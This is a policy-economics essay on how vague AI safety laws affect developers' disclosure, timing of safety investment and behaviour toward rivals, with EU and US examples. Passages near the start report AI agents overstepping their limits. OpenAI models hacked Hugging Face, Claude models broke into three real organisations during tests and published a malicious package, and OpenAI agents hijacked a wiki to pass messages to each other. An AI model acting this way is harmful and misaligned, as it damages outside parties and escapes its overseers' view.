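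The first public allegation came about six weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as having "high" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards its protocol required to prevent it from acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It called the wording ambiguous, promised to clarify it, and said it was confident that it had complied with the law. OpenAI could not have used this defence if its protocol had been precise.

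### Looser promises in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI had already loosened its protocol in April 2025, allowing itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. The conditions included announcing any such change publicly and first checking that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

Anthropic's safety policy originally committed it to hold back a model if the safeguards were inadequate for its dangers. In May 2025, about a week before releasing its first model under a stricter set of protections, the company narrowed the security requirement so it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it dropped the unconditional commitment to pause. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* magazine that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also argued that a single company could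 not meet some of the strictest requirements, and that it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. It did promise to disclose more, through regular public reports on risk.

Both companies gave competition as a reason, not legal liability. OpenAI also made its change before California passed its law, so the law can't explain it. Liability may still affect how developers divide their promises between documents. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California and described its older safety policy as voluntary. This let it set more ambitious goals in the voluntary policy without clearly risking state penalties for missing them, although deception law still covers both documents.

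### Two disclosures and an EU inquiry

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before anyone outside OpenAI knew who was responsible, and had already reported it to the police. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models had done it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

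OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. In the tests, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access and asked to break into a fictional target. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company, some of the machines did have access. In six runs, Claude broke into three organisations' real systems.

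In one incident, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations before publishing its account, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic admits in its account that checking all routes to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests in real time would have helped to reveal the problem sooner, and that both companies could have reviewed the logs more thoroughly. An official who wants to show that Anthropic assessed its risks badly could start with these admissions.

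OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about the rogue AI agent hacks before they became public, officials said on 31 July (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). In late August, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Some developers received none because they were already in close dialogue with the Commission, according to Nemko Digital's *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices*.

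By the end of October, the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for documents, judged what they handed over voluntarily to be insufficient, and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

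Outside researchers discovered a third incident, in which OpenAI's agents had taken over a disused German-language wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts, partly to pass messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Reuters had found that the company's leaders knew weeks before it said anything publicly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI later filed a report with the Commission, which would not say when it received the report. The date matters because the duty is to report "without undue delay".

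| Incident | Who brought it to light | Would it probably have become public anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | The attack was already public, but perhaps not who was behind it |
| Anthropic and three organisations | Anthropic | Perhaps not, since the two it reached had noticed nothing |
| OpenAI and the German wiki | Outside researchers | It did |

The attack on Hugging Face would have attracted scrutiny without any disclosure by OpenAI, although officials might not have known whom to question. According to The Record, it is unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack if Hugging Face had not analysed it first. The scrutiny of Anthropic's tests, by contrast, depends almost entirely on the company's own search. A developer that had never reviewed its old logs would have had nothing to report. The general round of requests in August would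 have reached many such developers, but the planned formal investigation reportedly covers only the two that had disclosed break-ins.

Anthropic looked for incidents and reported them, and so far it has reached the same stage of the process as a company whose main incident was already public. Calling this punishment for honesty would go too far. Anthropic's models did break into other people's systems, and a regulator that learned of this could hardly ignore it. The Commission also hasn't opened a case, found a breach or proposed a fine.

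The law's vague scope makes disclosure riskier. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the EU AI Act's exemption for testing before release probably meant the attack on Hugging Face did not have to be reported. Stanciuc writes that people familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research, but that legal experts have questioned whether the Act reaches that far. If Küsters is right, OpenAI and perhaps Anthropic told the Commission about incidents they had no duty to report, and the Commission may now use them to test a broad reading of the law.

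### Making disclosure cheaper than silence

Legal systems have several ways to protect firms that look for problems and report them. The most direct is a lower penalty for breaches that firms report themselves. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that this need not weaken deterrence. If a firm that stays silent has a 10 per cent chance of paying €50 million, its expected penalty is €5 million. If the regulator charges firms that report slightly less than €5 million, it will hear about the breach, save the cost of finding it, and deter almost as well as before.

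By the same arithmetic, a firm gains by reporting a breach only if the penalty for concealing it is more than 1/d times the penalty after a report, where d is the chance that someone else discovers the breach. When a victim has already called the police, d might be 80 per cent, and the penalty for concealment need only be a quarter higher. When the victims have noticed nothing, d might be 5 per cent, and the penalty would have to be 20 times as high. Disclosure is therefore least attractive in cases like Anthropic's, where nobody else is likely to find out.

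The US Environmental Protection Agency has tried this approach since the 1990s. If a company finds a violation through its own audits, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, the company can avoid the part of the penalty based on the violation's seriousness, but it must still give up any money it saved by breaking the rules. In 2011 Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found that facilities which reported their own violations and promised to police themselves later improved their environmental records and were inspected less. This suggests that self-reporting can reduce scrutiny over time, though companies that chose to report may have been improving already. In 2008 Short and Toffel had found that firms were more likely to report themselves after recent inspections or enforcement, so leniency seems to work best alongside a credible threat of enforcement.

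The EU's rules give AI model providers less certainty that they will get credit for reporting a breach. When national authorities set fines under other parts of the AI Act, they must consider how they learned of the breach, including whether the firm reported it. Article 101, which governs the Commission's fines on providers of general-purpose models, does not list this factor. It does require the Commission to act proportionately and to consider commitments the provider has made, and the Commission could still give credit for a voluntary report on grounds of proportionality.

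Another approach is to punish concealment more harshly. General Motors paid a civil penalty of $35 million in 2014, then the legal maximum, for reporting its ignition switch fault late. In 2015 it agreed to pay $900 million to settle criminal charges that it had hidden the fault from the regulator and misled customers. The EU can also fine a provider that supplies incomplete information, but under the same ceiling as for other breaches, so concealment could add little to a fine already near that ceiling.

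Firms can arrange some protection for themselves through legal privilege, which keeps confidential what a company tells its lawyers to obtain legal advice, but not the underlying facts. After an incident, lawyers can hire the investigators to try to bring their report under the privilege, but this does not always succeed. In 2020 an American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. In EU competition cases, the Court of Justice has refused to extend privilege to in-house lawyers, so internal legal advice may give a developer little protection from the Commission.

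Privilege can also damage the safety work it is meant to protect. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods (2023) interviewed people who handle cyberattacks and found that lawyers often discouraged investigators from writing down findings or recommendations and limited who could see them. As a result, the firm learns less from the incident and shares nothing that others could learn from. Anthropic's published account, which named the failures in its own testing and urged other laboratories to review theirs, would have been much harder to produce under that advice.

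In American courts, a plaintiff generally cannot use a repair made after an accident as proof that the product was defective before it, so a firm can improve its product without creating evidence against itself. The rule does not cover tests that a firm ran before the accident, which is when an AI developer does most of its safety work. Extending similar protection to those tests would encourage developers to run them, but such a rule would also have kept Ford's crash results from the jury. A narrower version could protect findings that a firm promptly acted on and reported. This would remove a diligent firm's main reason to test less, while still letting plaintiffs use evidence that a careless firm had found a danger and ignored it.

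## Investing early or waiting for clarity

A developer that has decided to look for dangers still has to choose when to build the systems that deal with them. The models so far have treated care as an amount, so they do not distinguish a firm that spends €10 million on safety today from one that plans to spend the same sum after officials publish guidance. Waiting leaves the public less protected in the meantime, but it saves the firm from paying for measures that the guidance turns out not to call for.

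### What it costs to move first

Economists use the term *real option* for an investment that a firm can postpone but not undo. The name comes from financial options, which let their holder buy a share later at a fixed price. Robert Pindyck explained the theory using a hypothetical factory in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990), and he and Avinash Dixit set it out in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*.

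A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the factory is worth $1,100 on average, so a firm that builds it now gains $300 on average. A firm that waits a year and builds only if the price rises gains $386 on average, because it doesn't build a factory that would earn only $50 a year. Waiting is better unless the factory costs less than about $642.

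This result holds only if the firm can't sell the factory for what it paid and can put off building it. Otherwise, it should build today. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel found that, under quite ordinary assumptions, a firm that meets both conditions may do best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its costs.

Much safety spending has the same features. Suppose a safety programme costs €10 million now, and there is a 40 per cent chance that guidance in a year's time will force the firm to redo part of it for €6 million. Investing early then costs €12.4 million on average. A firm that waits for the guidance builds the right programme once, for €10 million. Investing early therefore pays only if a year without protection would cost the firm more than €2.4 million in expected harm, liability and lost trust. (If the firm could earn 10 per cent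 on its money in the meantime, the figure would be about €3.1 million.)

Suppose a year without the programme causes €4 million of expected harm. A diligent firm expects to bear all of it. One careless firm does too, but pays twice as much for the programme and any rework. A second careless firm has ordinary costs but expects to bear only a quarter of the harm. The figures in the table are in millions of euros.

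| Firm | Expected rework | Firm's own cost of an unprotected year | Firm's choice | Better choice for society | Firm invests now if the chance of rework is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diligent | 2.4 | 4 | Invest now | Invest now | 67% |
| Careless because care is costly | 4.8 | 4 | Wait | Wait | 33% |
| Careless because others bear the harm | 2.4 | 1 | Wait | Invest now | 17% |

A firm for which care is expensive is right to wait, since rushing would waste more than it saved. A firm that passes most of the harm on to others also waits, but the public bears most of the harm. A regulator can't tell the two apart from outside by when they invest, just as it can't by how much care they take.

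The diligent firm also waits if it thinks the chance of rework is 80 per cent. None of this depends on firms disliking risk. In his 1983 paper *Frameworks for Analyzing the Effects of Risk and Environmental Regulations on Productivity*, Kip Viscusi showed that uncertainty about future rules distorts irreversible investments even when firms care only about average outcomes.

A firm that waits for guidance can be wrong about when it will arrive as well as what it will require. If the guidance takes three years instead of one, three unprotected years cost the third firm in the table €3 million, more than the €2.4 million of expected rework from investing early. A firm that decides each year to wait, expecting guidance within twelve months, can end up waiting three years without ever having chosen to.

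The argument also applies only to the part of a programme that guidance could make useless. Suppose €4 million of the €10 million pays for things any sensible guidance would want, such as experienced testers and good records of what a model did, and the other €6 million pays for software and paperwork in a format that officials might change. The firm can buy the first part now at little risk and postpone the rest. Delaying tests of a model that is about to go on sale also makes little sense, because the results matter most before release. Real options theory is therefore a decent reason to delay compliance software but a poor reason to delay tests.

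### Power stations waiting for a judge

The best evidence on protective spending comes from American coal-fired power stations. In 2005 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced a rule to cut sulphur dioxide in 28 eastern states. From 2010, power stations there would have to surrender two pollution permits instead of one for each ton they emitted. Florida, Minnesota and Texas argued in court that the rule should not cover them. The court took until December 2008 to decide, and excused only Minnesota.

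*Waiting on the Courts* (Dorsey, 2017) compared generating units in the three states with those elsewhere under the rule. A unit could cut its pollution by installing a scrubber, which is expensive to build but cheap to run. It could also burn low-sulphur coal or buy permits, both of which are easy to stop. Among units without a scrubber in 2004, those in the three states were 12 percentage points less likely to have installed one by 2009. In 2010, after the ruling, units in Florida and Texas became more likely than the others to install them.

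The published version, *Waiting for the Courts* (2019), reports that units with less certainty cut their pollution by 13 per cent less on average, and that the delay added $124 million to compliance costs. Dorsey's working paper had put that figure at $252 million, so the estimate is sensitive to the method. The working paper also found that Minnesota's power stations saved money by waiting, since the rule never applied to them.

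Dorsey found the same pattern among companies that ran power stations in both groups of states, which makes it less likely that the three states were just home to companies that disliked spending on pollution control. Units in the three states had also responded like the others to an earlier sulphur rule. The catch-up after the ruling is what the theory predicts, but it is harder to say how much of the delay came from the option to wait. The lawsuit also reduced the chance that the rule would apply at all, and even a firm that could not wait would spend less on a rule that might never apply.

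The effect also depended on who would pay for a mistake. Regulators let many American utilities add the cost of a scrubber to their prices, so customers bear the loss if it proves unnecessary. The lawsuit's effect on these utilities' units was about a third as large as its effect on units that sold power in competitive markets. This suggests that a government could speed up safety investment by sharing the cost of rework, for instance by accepting older methods for a time after it publishes new ones. AI developers currently have no such protection.

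### Building wind farms is different

Studies of renewable energy find the same reluctance. Fabrizio (2013), in *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, studied state laws that required American electricity suppliers to buy a share of their power from renewable sources. Investors had to guess whether a state would keep its law. Fabrizio estimated how likely a state was to repeal it by checking whether the state had repealed an earlier, unrelated reform of its electricity market. Twenty-four states passed such reforms between 1996 and 2001, and eight later repealed them.

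*Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Fabrizio, 2011), an earlier presentation of the work, gives the averages. After a renewable energy law took effect, states with no history of repeal added 204 megawatts of new capacity a year, up from 28. States with such a history added 108 megawatts, up from 45. Legislatures in the two groups may have differed in other ways, and the sample had only 49 states. But Fabrizio found no sign that investment trends already differed before the laws, or that the laws themselves differed.

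Holburn (2012) compared Texas with the Canadian province of Ontario. Texas passed its 2015 target for renewable capacity before the end of 2010, while Ontario reached barely half of its 2010 target. Holburn considers regulatory risk in Ontario one cause among several. Bettarelli, Furceri and colleagues, in *Uncertainty and Innovation in Renewable Energy*, found that rises in economic and policy uncertainty led to long-lasting falls in green energy patents across 81 economies between 1976 and 2020. The falls were larger where environmental rules were weaker. Their measure doesn't separate vague laws from other sources of uncertainty, but the results fit the idea that firms under weak pressure are the first to stop investing.

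A company that puts off building a wind farm because of uncertainty loses the income from its electricity, but a power company that puts off fitting a scrubber goes on selling the same electricity, so it has less reason to hurry. Safety programmes usually don't produce anything to sell either, so safety spending at an AI developer is closer to the scrubber, at least for a careless firm that expects few customers to notice whether it has spent the money.

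Doubt about the law could in theory make an AI developer postpone the model as well as the safety programme, which would leave the public no worse protected. In Viscusi's model, uncertain firms cut both pollution controls and new production. But Pindyck points out that a firm can't wait when a rival may take the market first, and this applies far more to releasing a new model than to the safety work behind it. A developer in a race therefore has a strong reason to hurry the model but not the protections, unless the law or its customers make the release depend on them.

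Uncertainty can also speed up investment. *Feed-in Tariff Contract Schemes and Regulatory Uncertainty* models a government that guarantees prices for renewable electricity but may cut them before an investor signs a contract. In the model, investors build sooner when a cut is more likely, because a signed contract locks in the old terms. Congress repeatedly renewed support for American wind power for short periods, and the economist Luming Chen argues that such expiry dates steer investors towards near-term incentives when they should be planning for longer. Uncertainty therefore speeds up investment when acting early secures a benefit, but delays it when acting early risks a loss. A vague safety duty mostly encourages delay, because firms that invest early rarely get a promise that their safety programmes will count as compliance later.

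### When the best firm sets the benchmark

Like guidance, the standard a firm must meet can change after it invests. The EU's "state of the art" requirement for testing the most powerful models can tighten whenever a leading developer improves its tests. New EU amendments extend this idea to a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on selling AI systems that can foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), safeguards are adequate if they match "state-of-the-art measures" and demonstrably work, so when one company builds a better filter, every other company's filter may no longer be adequate.

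When a regulator tightens its requirement after seeing what a firm has invented, the change can hurt the inventor, which economists call the *ratchet effect*. It can also help the inventor, because the tougher requirement may cost its rivals more than it costs the inventor. In Puller's (2006) model of industries with a few large firms, whether a firm wants to influence the requirement depends on which effect is larger.

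Suppose a developer spends €20 million a year meeting the required level of care. By spending €5 million a year on research, it could find a method that reaches the same level for €12 million. Officials may respond by requiring more care, which would raise the developer's compliance costs to €18 million even with the new method. Rivals without the method would then have to spend €30 million, and the developer might win customers worth €4 million a year from them.

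| After the discovery | Saved on compliance | Customers won from rivals | Net gain after research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement stays the same | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Requirement rises and rivals copy the method | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| Requirement rises and rivals can't copy it | 2 | 4 | 1 |

If rivals can copy the method, the research is worthwhile only if the developer thinks the chance of a tougher requirement is below 50 per cent. A regulator that always tightened the rules after a discovery would get fewer discoveries, but if it never did, old methods would stay in use. *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards* reaches the related conclusion that a government may sometimes do best to threaten stricter rules that it will impose with some probability but not certainty.

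Carmakers in California faced an unusually pure version of the ratchet. A 1960 state law made exhaust controls compulsory once officials certified two devices that worked, so any company that invented one would bring the requirement closer for the whole industry. The carmakers said they could not be ready before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state certified four devices, all from outside firms, and the carmakers then found they could fit their own controls to the 1966 models. In 1969 the US Department of Justice accused the largest carmakers and their trade association of conspiring since 1953 to hold back research on pollution controls, and they settled the case without admitting to a conspiracy.

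The Clean Air Act of 1970 removed this reason for holding back by setting a target that carmakers' own progress could not make tougher. It required cuts of 90 per cent in two exhaust pollutants by 1975, whether or not the technology existed by then. The industry won several extensions, but most American cars of the 1975 model year had catalytic converters.

Table saws show both sides of Puller's contest. Around 2000 the American inventor Steven Gass developed a saw that stops its blade within milliseconds of touching skin. The big manufacturers declined to license the technology, and his company, SawStop, began selling its own saws. In 2003 SawStop asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission to require such protection. The commission proposed a rule in 2017, and critics objected that SawStop's patents would give the company a near monopoly. In 2024 SawStop promised to give up its most important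 patent if the rule took effect.

Courts acted before the commission did. In 2010 a jury awarded $1.5 million to Carlos Osorio, a worker who had injured his hand on a Ryobi saw without this protection, and an appeal court upheld the verdict the next year. One company's invention had changed what a jury expected of a reasonable saw. A careful manufacturer that fitted the technology only to its expensive models might reasonably have worried about how juries would judge its cheaper ones.

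DuPont, once the largest maker of the CFC gases that damage the ozone layer, researched substitutes in the 1970s but stopped around 1980, when new American restrictions looked unlikely. In 1986 it began to support international limits on production, and governments agreed on them in Montreal the following year. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that the limits suited DuPont commercially, because it was better placed than smaller producers to sell the substitutes.

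These cases suggest that the ratchet discourages a firm most when rivals can copy its methods without paying. AI developers often publish their safety tests, and researchers move between laboratories, so a better test spreads quickly. This is good for safety, but the inventor has paid for the research and now faces a higher standard. A developer could keep its best methods secret, which would slow the ratchet and leave other models less safe.

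A firm that adopts a safety practice early sometimes gains an advantage when regulators start to expect it of everyone. Anthropic, for example, searched its old test runs for break-ins before any law clearly required it. If officials now expect every developer to do the same, Anthropic's rivals will have to pay for work that it has already done. A careless developer, which rarely invents such practices, does best when the standard stays where it is. It may lobby to keep it there, or wait to see whether anybody enforces the new one.

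### The EU postpones its own deadline

Firms learned the value of waiting first-hand from the EU AI Act's high-risk duties, which cover uses such as screening job applicants and were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Act's wording is broad, and firms were supposed to rely on technical standards to learn what it required in practice.

In May 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for the AI Act by April 2025. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the two bodies missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management at firms that provide AI systems, in October 2026, and are still working on the rest.

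Part of the reason is probably that the Commission asked for the standards more than a year before the EU published the final Act, so the committees began work on a text that lawmakers were still changing. The committees also write by consensus among national bodies, which is slow even for familiar products, and few engineers have turned a duty to protect fundamental rights into a specification. Several member states were also late in choosing the authorities to enforce the duties.

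In November 2025 the Commission proposed to tie the start date of the duties to the standards. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) explains that the duties would have begun six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that enough support was available, depending on the type of system, with final dates in December 2027 and August 2028. Among lobby groups, SME United, which represents small firms, wanted the link to the standards, while the technology association CCIA Europe preferred fixed dates.

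Lawmakers adopted fixed dates, the latest ones in the proposal. The duties for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices on 2 August 2028. This settles when the duties begin but not what they will require. If the standards are late again, firms will have to interpret the Act's open wording for themselves. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has mainly given itself more time.

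The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A firm that wanted to be ready for August had to spend long before it could be sure of the postponement. A firm that correctly guessed in November 2025 that the deadline would move kept its money for at least another 16 months.

Nobody seems to have surveyed firms that had already prepared about what they spent or how much of the work they will have to redo. The Commission did not do a separate impact assessment of the proposal because it considered the changes technical. It did estimate that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, but firms can't save money they have already spent. Niestadt reports that in the Commission's consultation, several business representatives asked for later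 deadlines, while small and medium-sized firms mostly asked for guidance and simpler compliance instead of changes to the law. This is weak evidence about early investors, but it suggests that many smaller firms cared more about knowing what to do than about having more time.

The postponement may also make firms doubt the next deadline. Fabrizio found that investors trusted a state less if it had repealed an earlier law. The EU postponed its duties rather than repealing them, but a firm deciding in early 2027 whether to prepare for December has a recent reason to expect another delay. The diligent firm in the earlier example, which waits because it thinks rework is likely, has more reason to wait if it also thinks the duty might be postponed again.

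Developers of the most powerful models have much less reason to wait, because the EU left their deadline unchanged and can already fine them. They can't wait for technical standards either, because by October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked anyone to write them for general-purpose models. A code of practice partly substitutes for these standards, but only a technical standard would create a legal presumption that a provider complied.

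Besides delaying the duties for high-risk systems, the amendments exempt some of those systems from them. A provider that lawfully sells at least one unit of a system before the duties start can keep selling the same type without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Like the guaranteed electricity price, this rewards a provider for acting before the terms get worse, but here the provider gets the reward by launching early and doesn't need to spend anything on safety. A provider with a mediocre recruitment tool could launch it in November 2027 and sell it for years under the old rules.

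The same clause could penalise a diligent provider for improving its product. If the provider redesigns an older tool to reduce bias, the change may count as significant, and it would have to meet every high-risk duty for that tool, while a careless provider that leaves the bias alone keeps its exemption. How often this happens will depend on how officials interpret "significant", and a provider has to decide whether to make the improvement before it knows how they will.

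## When a careful firm has careless rivals or partners

How much a firm should spend on safety also depends on what other firms do. An AI developer may count on the companies that build products with its model to add their own safeguards, or it may lose customers to a rival that releases a model before finishing its tests. A weak or vague duty changes what each company expects of the others, so it can affect even firms it doesn't cover.

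### Two companies, one product

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. In Fast Company, Laufer gives the example of a company that turns such a model into an application for clinical notes.

The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both, with penalties strict enough that nobody breaks it. The two companies then agree how to share the revenue. Next, the developer decides how safe to make the model, and finally the specialist decides how much safety to add. Either company can walk away if it would lose money, and then both earn nothing.

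Suppose customers pay more for a safer product, so that its revenue equals its final level of safety. The companies split the revenue equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The table applies Laufer and colleagues' formulas to this case.

| Minimum for developer | Minimum for specialist | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
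|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| None | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.50 | None | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the product reaches a safety level of 0.50. If a rule sets a minimum of 0.49 for the specialist alone, the developer knows that the specialist must make up whatever is missing. The developer therefore adds nothing, and the specialist does all the work for almost no profit. The product ends up slightly less safe than without the rule.

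A lower minimum does more damage. At a minimum of 0.38, the product loses about a quarter of its safety. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by acting as if there were no rule. A minimum of 0.50 or more can't make the product less safe than it would be without a rule, but it can leave the specialist with no profit.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak safety minimum for the specialist backfires however the companies split the revenue, as long as each gets a share. In their own version of the example, the companies agree on the split after hearing the rule, and the developer adds almost as much safety as before but takes about 88 per cent of the revenue. In simulations where the companies could also spend on performance, the developer spent only on performance when the rule applied only to its partner.

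The rule does this damage only if the developer would have taken some care without it, since a developer that was taking no care has none to cut. A weak rule for the specialist therefore gives a diligent developer a reason to become careless, which leaves a diligent specialist worse off.

### When rules help both companies

In the last row of the table, minimums for both companies double the product's safety and raise both profits by a third. The companies could not have reached this result through promises alone. Once the developer had added 0.50, the specialist would earn most by adding only 0.25, leaving the developer with less profit than it made without any rule. The developer foresees this and adds less. Binding minimums let each company rely on the other, so Laufer and colleagues describe regulation as a commitment device.

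They prove that both companies gain if each minimum is slightly above what that company would do without a rule, and the specialist's minimum rises by twice as much as the developer's, so that each company adds the same extra amount. In the example, both gain until the minimums reach 0.75 for the developer and 1.50 for the finished product. Beyond that, they would be better off with no rules.

A minimum for the developer alone raises safety to 0.75, but it cuts the developer's profit by a third and raises the specialist's by two-thirds. The EU is temporarily close to this arrangement, because its duties on the most powerful models already apply but it has postponed its duties on many high-risk uses.

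### Competition between the companies that adapt a model

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers a developer with several competing customers, such as travel agencies that use its model to answer travellers' questions. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses money or reputation. The developer doesn't pay for the accident, but it can charge more for access to a safer model.

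Each agency aims for a fixed level of safety. Suppose this takes 100 units of safety training. If the developer provides 40, each agency adds 60, and if it provides 70, each adds 30. The developer's training helps every agency, while an agency's own training helps only itself. The developer may still do too little, because the agencies' fees don't cover the whole benefit. The agencies would gain collectively by paying for more, but each negotiates its own fee.

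The agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because a safer agency takes business from its rivals. By Tsoy's formulas, if five agencies sell fairly similar services, a reduction in one agency's accident costs is worth about 2.3 times as much to that agency as to the industry. But competition can also reduce safety, because it leaves each agency with less profit to cover the cost.

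In Tsoy's model, no minimum safety standard lowers total safety. A minimum below the agencies' target changes nothing, and one above it makes the agencies aim higher without leading the developer to do less. A minimum for the developer alone makes the agencies add less, but never by enough to reduce the total. Very strict minimums could still drive companies out of the market.

The two papers disagree because they make different assumptions about how a specialist responds to a developer that cuts corners. Tsoy's agencies make up for the missing safety work for their own benefit, so a weak rule gives the developer nothing new to exploit. In Laufer and colleagues' game, extra safety gets steadily more expensive for the specialist. Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 however much the developer has done, so only the rule makes it compensate for a careless developer. Tsoy's assumption suits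 accidents that embarrass the company using the model, and he excludes catastrophic risks. When strangers bear the harm, as in a cyberattack, an agency has little reason of its own to make up for a careless developer.

### What vagueness would add

Both papers assume that everyone knows the minimum and that the regulator enforces it perfectly, so they show the effects of weak rules but not of vague ones. However, Laufer and colleagues' game can be extended to include legal uncertainty.

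Suppose the law requires "adequate" safety from the specialist, and the developer thinks there is an even chance that the specialist will take this to mean 0.49. Otherwise the specialist will ignore the duty and add its usual 0.25. The developer's best choice is to add 0.125, half of what it would add without a rule. The product then reaches 0.49 if the specialist complies and 0.375 if it doesn't. The average is 0.43, which is lower than with a clear minimum of 0.49 or with no rule. Safety falls because the developer cuts its own effort in the hope that the specialist will comply, and sometimes the specialist doesn't.

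Vagueness could also make the product safer than it was without a rule. If the penalty is severe, a diligent specialist might aim for 0.60 to be sure of avoiding it. The developer would still add only about 0.05, so the specialist would pay for nearly all the care and earn nothing.

Vague minimums also work less well as a commitment device. Suppose a developer must add 0.50 to a product's safety and its partner must raise the total to 1.00, but the partner might persuade officials that 0.75 is adequate. The developer is better off than without rules only if it thinks the partner is more likely than not to comply in full.

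### The cost of waiting alone

A careless rival does more direct harm to a diligent firm than a careless partner does, because it can take the firm's customers. Suppose two developers could each wait six weeks to finish their safety work. If both wait, each loses €10 million in sales. If one waits while the other releases its model, the first loses €50 million and the second gains €20 million. Waiting also prevents harm that would cost the diligent developer €35 million but the careless one only €5 million, because the careless one expects others to bear the rest.

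| Developer's choice (results in € million) | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Diligent developer waits | +25 | −15 |
| Diligent developer releases | +20 | 0 |
| Careless developer waits | −5 | −45 |
| Careless developer releases | +20 | 0 |

The careless developer never waits unless it fears a penalty. The diligent one waits only if it thinks its rival is more than 75 per cent likely to wait too. An expected penalty of more than €25 million would make the careless developer wait if the diligent one did. If the fine is €60 million, the careless developer would have to believe it had a more than 42 per cent chance of being fined.

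Under a vague duty, the careless developer may think it can argue its way out of a fine and release its model. The diligent developer expects this and releases its model too. Even if it is sure what the law requires of it, it takes less care because it doubts that the law will restrain its rival.

Careless firms can also argue that their competitors do no better, but American courts have sometimes rejected this defense. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive forecasts. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but the court held these owners liable because a whole industry can lag behind reasonable care. An open-ended duty allows a judge to rule this way, whereas a specific rule based on normal practice would have protected the owners.

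In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow the automated development of AI. Anthropic and OpenAI had already cited competition when they loosened their safety policies.

### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's limits

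In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down. His sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), proposed a law requiring companies to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model, submit to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The law would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, and let the government block models that posed an unacceptable risk.

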